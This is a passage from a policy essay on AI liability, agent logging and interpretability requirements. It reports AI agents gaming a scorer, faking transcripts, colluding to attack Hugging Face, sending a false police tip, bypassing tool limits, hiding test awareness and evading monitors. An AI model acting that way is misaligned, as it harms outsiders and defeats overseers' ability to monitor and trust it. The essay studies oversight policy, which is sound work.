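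A more serious objection is that the law will keep requiring today's tests after they are outdated. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than legislation can. Complaints about how HITECH's detailed rules shaped health records support this argument. The current AI laws avoid the problem by not naming particular tests, but this makes them vague, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. FRONTIER's July version would have let a regulator set the minimum requirements for frameworks and revise them without a new act of Congress.

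Finally, a legal minimum can become a maximum. A developer that would have tested for three months may stop after one if that is all the law requires, especially if a rival does. A federal minimum can also limit what states require. The June draft would have overridden many state laws, and for that reason Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it harmful overall, though the best federal plan so far. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly objected that a draft Anthropic had circulated to legislators was much weaker than FRONTIER, and feared that passing it would use up Congress's willingness to act.

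The sponsors of the December bills seem to have accepted the point about states, since none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups had asked the Senate in September to preserve stronger state laws and require independent audits.

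That leaves developers free to stop at the minimum. SAFE would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. A developer that passed every required test would still have to pay if its agent broke into another company's database, so it would have a reason to keep looking for faults after the official tests ended. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks liability would give the other duties consequences, provided that passing the tests does not excuse a developer from paying for severe harm. But a workable standard of liability is difficult to write, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters.

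## Should logging and interpretability be required in the same way?

A court deciding whether a developer should pay for its agent's actions needs to know what the agent did, and logs can supply that evidence. Software companies have kept logs for decades, and a law could already specify most of what an AI agent's log should contain. Interpretability is less mature. It has started to help with real investigations, but researchers can't yet say how often its methods miss a problem, and two leading teams have changed direction since the start of 2025.

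### What a useful log contains

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. At about 11:30 that night, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude filled in the form with an invented sighting and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions and the tip, which are enough to reconstruct most of a log entry:

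| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | July 18, 2026, about 11:30 p.m. |
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5, with its exact version and settings |
| Identity | Test run 4417, started by the web-tasks team (invented) |
| Instructions | Perform example tasks on this page; never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive |
| Input | The text of the page, which did not describe a suspect |
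| Reasoning | Whatever the model wrote before it acted |
| Tool call | Browser: submit the police tip form |
| Content sent | A claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page |
| Result | The website's reply |
| Seal | A code calculated from this entry and the previous seal |

The tool call and the content show that Claude sent a tip. Showing that the tip was false also requires the text of the page, which gave no description for anyone to match. The instructions show that Anthropic was partly at fault, because its rules did not exclude forms. Engineers can repeat the test if they have the exact version and settings.

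The seal protects the log against later changes. Each one is:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous seal, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes. If somebody edits entry 500, its seal no longer matches, and recalculating it changes every later seal. An auditor who holds a copy of the latest seal will notice the change. But a seal can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start, like those in eClinicalWorks's audit log.

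### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

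OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the records showed that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an error, and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The reasoning in the transcripts suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. A log of their actions alone would have shown the break-in but might easily have left the motive unclear.

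The records also had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Parts of some transcripts also disappeared when agents reset their computing environments.

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. METR found the extra data substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI cooperated willingly and hired outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike, to check its own findings. A less willing developer might have stopped at the first set, so a logging law should let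 investigators choose which records they see.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Some found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, but its automated search missed some. A seal would not have helped, because the text was already false when the system recorded it. A better defence is a second record that the agent can't reach, such as the network's list of connections, which investigators can compare with the transcript.

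### Europe's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and for AI that performs safety functions in products such as medical devices. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work after they are sold. The provider and the organization that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as a data protection law, requires otherwise.

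The Act lists what the log must contain for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems' logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to judge which events matter until technical standards give more detail.

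In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write those standards, but they missed their 2025 deadline. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a separate standard for AI logging.

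This delay is weak evidence that logging is hard to standardise, because it also covers harder subjects, including accuracy and human oversight. Regulators could publish a short list of log fields for agents without waiting for standards on those subjects.

The rules would also miss much of what went wrong in 2026. They cover systems based on their intended use, so a general-purpose coding agent usually falls outside them. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, and the police tip and the Hugging Face attack both came from a developer's own tests.

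Six months may be too short as well. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in only in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across the relevant transcripts while collecting material for METR. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence by then, and one that kept them for only 30 days would also have lost the police tip.

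### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storing text is cheap. METR describes the transcripts as often many millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters in English. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, the whole set would take up:

1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 26 gigabytes

At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs roughly 50 cents a month. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost about $10,000 a month if they averaged one megabyte each. Screenshots, video and backup copies would add to this, but storage costs give a frontier developer little reason to delete its logs after six months.

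Analysing logs is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse transcripts over six days, or around $300 per transcript, although this included experiments and repeated analyses. At that rate, analysing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would cost about $2.8 billion. Developers therefore have to screen most records cheaply and closely analyse only a few.

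Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and work. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. A law requiring every company to keep every conversation for years would create the same conflict for all of them and give hackers much more to steal.

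A developer's own tests and internal agents involve far less private information than customers' conversations, and the worst known incidents of 2026 happened there. Lawmakers could therefore require full logs of those tests and agents first. For customers' conversations, they could set a shorter retention period and require the company to keep a record longer only if a monitor flags it.

Trade secrets limit what a company will publish. OpenAI let METR publish no more than thirty extracts of the agents' original reasoning, although METR's private report contained over 100, and also removed some numbers. A rival could learn from such details how OpenAI trains its models. But METR had read the full transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. An inspector with similar access could examine a company's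 logs on its premises, so the logs would not have to be released.

### Who reads the logs?

Anthropic had a record of the false police tip from the night Claude sent it, but Novaknown reports that the company did not find it until September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police nine days after that. The police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

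Anthropic also found in the transcripts that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, and had used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). How well this works depends on how common the behaviour is. If reviewers check a random share *r* of transcripts, and something appears in *n* of them, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

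1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Reviewers who read a 1% sample of transcripts have a 1% chance of seeing a single false tip and a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Sampling is a good way to find widespread behaviour, provided the reviewers recognise it, but finding a single serious act requires some check on every transcript.

Speed mattered more in the Hugging Face case. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running on the test. OpenAI is judging its own product, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Still, nobody was reading the text in which the agents openly discussed their plans.

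Even a correct alert can fail if people ignore it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. For its cybersecurity tests, it has since added software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers to continuously monitor models that lack the usual cyber safeguards.

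A law that only required developers to store logs would have changed little in any of these cases. A law could also set the share of agent activity that a developer must screen, and how soon it must review an alert and tell the people affected. An auditor could test compliance by placing a few harmless fake incidents, like the Leapfrog test's invented patients, in the logs without warning and timing the developer's response.

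### Why regulators shouldn't grade a model's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning was among the most useful evidence in METR's investigation, but developers can easily make this evidence unreliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, recommends monitoring the reasoning but warns that it may not stay readable. If a developer rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to produce it while behaving as before. Anthropic tries to avoid this kind of training, but found in 2026 that it had accidentally trained this way in a fraction of runs.

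If a regulator fined companies for every alarming passage in their logs, developers would have a reason to train their agents not to write them, and investigators would lose their best evidence. It would be safer to penalise companies for their agents' harmful actions and for failing to respond to them.

Models' written reasoning may become less useful even without bad rules. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI companies should not make their systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will have to examine their internal computations.

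### What interpretability can do now

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, describes two main ways to study a model's internal activity. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Single neurons are a poor choice of part because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In concept-based work, researchers start with an idea such as deception and look for activity that correlates with it.

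The simplest concept-based tool is a probe. To build one, researchers might record a model's activations, *a*, while it produces honest and dishonest statements. They then find weights, *w*, that give dishonest statements a high score:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

A probe takes so little compute that it can run all the time, but it can detect something that only correlates with dishonesty. If most of the dishonest examples in its training data were about money, the probe might be detecting the topic of money instead.

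Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see what happens. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes. The model had scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The change only partly removed the model's awareness and might have affected other behaviour too, so 8% isn't an exact measure of how it would act in real use. But the experiment showed that the 0% score was wrong, which the ordinary tests had not done.

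Newer tools turn a model's internal activity into text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a 2026 research digest, describes natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into plain-language descriptions. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these autoencoders revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing this down. Another tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates how small changes in a model's internal activity would affect its later output, and uses these estimates to list the concepts the model is working with.

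METR's investigation used none of these methods. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for "interpretability" and related words and found none. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. METR therefore could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

If a developer keeps the model and the transcripts, investigators can feed the text back in and recreate nearly the same activations, so the developer doesn't have to save them. Saving them at the time would have been expensive. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer would produce about 2 megabytes of activations per token. For 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each, that is 13 million gigabytes, which would cost about $260,000 a month to store, compared with 50 cents for the text. A useful rule for both logging and interpretability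 would therefore be to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let approved investigators run it.

### Why the leading teams changed direction

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text was going better. Tools that do this already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

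The team also has more urgent work. After an agent attacks a real system, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what prompted the attack. Anthropic has used interpretability to investigate these questions in its inquiries into the 2026 break-ins, along with experiments that rerun the model in slightly altered situations.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda and colleagues describe as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic" work on specific safety problems, with measurable results. In a passage Henry quotes, they wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. The Hugging Face attack involved all three.

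These changes make it harder to write a law requiring interpretability, because the people who know the methods best have only recently revised their view of what the methods are for. The changes don't mean that interpretability has failed, since both teams are concentrating on the methods that have proved most useful, and Anthropic's monitors are in daily use.

### Four ways to promote interpretability

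| Policy | What it would involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Government pays for new methods | Outside researchers may lack access to the best models |
| Researcher access | Developers let approved outsiders study their models' internals | Risk of leaks and theft |
| Disclosure | Developers report which methods they used and what they found | Reports may become a formality |
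| Required result | Developers may release a model only if the tools find nothing dangerous | A clean result proves little, and developers could train for it |

Funding could make a large difference because the field is small. *Monitoring concepts*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on cheap monitors for hidden misalignment. Paying for another 50 would increase that group by at least half and cost $25 million a year, assuming $500,000 each for salary and computing. As with tax credits, some of the money would raise existing researchers' pay unless the programme also trained new ones.

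The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, methods of controlling AI systems, and their resistance to attack. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan set priorities but no budget.

As with other grants, the money would achieve more if researchers could also study models that the public can't download. The public demonstration of an improved J-lens runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Results from such models may not carry over to the larger models that matter most. Developers have good reason not to hand over those larger models, since a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. They could instead let researchers work on company premises, or run approved experiments for them and return the results.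 METR's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic show that outsiders can get much more access than usual when the company agrees, so a law would make the most difference when a company refuses.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case for disclosure in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model, but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first. He still opposed requiring companies to use interpretability, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. Instead, he wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before release, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see which behaved more responsibly. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly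 to gain time for the research.

Amodei's company had one of the strongest interpretability teams, so such a rule would make it look good. But the argument doesn't depend on that, and it is still fairly convincing. Lindsey's assessment, published in December 2026, suggests that the tools are useful but have not reached Amodei's goal for 2027.

Disclosure has two difficulties of its own. First, a company could write a vague paragraph about its methods and repeat it for every model. Regulators could make this harder by asking for specifics, such as how many transcripts the company examined, what the tools found, what they were known to miss and whether the result changed a decision. Second, models learn from public text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which training models on documents about monitors led them to evade those monitors. Developers should therefore publish their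 findings but give the exact design of a monitor only to the regulator.

### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose a law allowed a release only if interpretability tools found no sign of deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but warns that failure to do so "tells us little", as Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*. A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and *d* the chance that the tools would detect it. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result is:

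*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

If *p* is 10%, a clean result reduces the danger only to 5.3% when *d* is 50%, but to 0.6% when *d* is 95%. So the value of the requirement depends almost entirely on *d*, which nobody knows for the frontier models now in use.

The requirement could also reduce *d*. A developer whose model failed would be tempted to retrain it until it passed, and the model might learn to keep the same tendency in a form the tool couldn't read. When Anthropic added monitors to its training tasks in 2026, it modified them to avoid teaching the model to evade monitoring. A company that couldn't release a product until it passed would be under much more pressure to train against the tool.

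A different rule should apply when a tool does reveal signs of deception. The developer could have to report them, investigate, and explain why it considers the model safe to release. This rule would use interpretability for what it does well, although it might discourage some companies from looking. Requiring companies to disclose their methods as well would reveal when one had decided not to look.

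### What an early requirement would freeze in place

A lawmaker who wanted to require interpretability in early 2025 might well have chosen sparse autoencoders, then a leading method for separating a network's activity into features. That same year, Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from them on practical tasks. By mid-2026 Anthropic had introduced the J-lens. That October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activity and discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, another improved version. They asked readers to treat the work like a preliminary experiment described at a lab meeting.

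If a law had named the J-lens in July, developers would have had to keep using it after a better tool appeared, either alone or alongside the new one. Specialists are scarce, so producing the required readings would have taken time from their research. A certifier might also have trained staff and written tests for the old tool, and companies that sold it would have had an interest in keeping the rule. HITECH's detailed requirements also took up vendors' time, even though record software was already an established product.

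A vaguer law requiring "adequate interpretability" would avoid naming a tool, but a company could satisfy it with almost anything. It might also commit companies to the wrong goal. In 2024, lawmakers could reasonably have defined adequacy as explaining a model's main mechanisms, which the leading teams no longer treat as their primary goal.

Waiting is also risky, especially if written reasoning becomes less reliable before the new tools are ready. In the meantime, regulators could require developers to measure and report how well monitors can follow each new model, as OpenAI did for Astra. Developers wouldn't have to use any particular technique, and regulators could treat a sharp fall from one model to the next as a sign that the logs were becoming less informative.

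Regulators could reconsider a stronger requirement once they had measured *d*. To measure it, they could ask researchers to plant hidden faults in models and see whether independent teams found them. Anthropic has already made a suitable model, which it deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks and which then attacked simulated systems to get a better score. If teams found the faults in 20 out of 20 such models, regulators could be 95% confident that the methods detect at least 86% of faults of that kind. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so the test should also include models that have caused real incidents. This is another reason to require developers to preserve those models.
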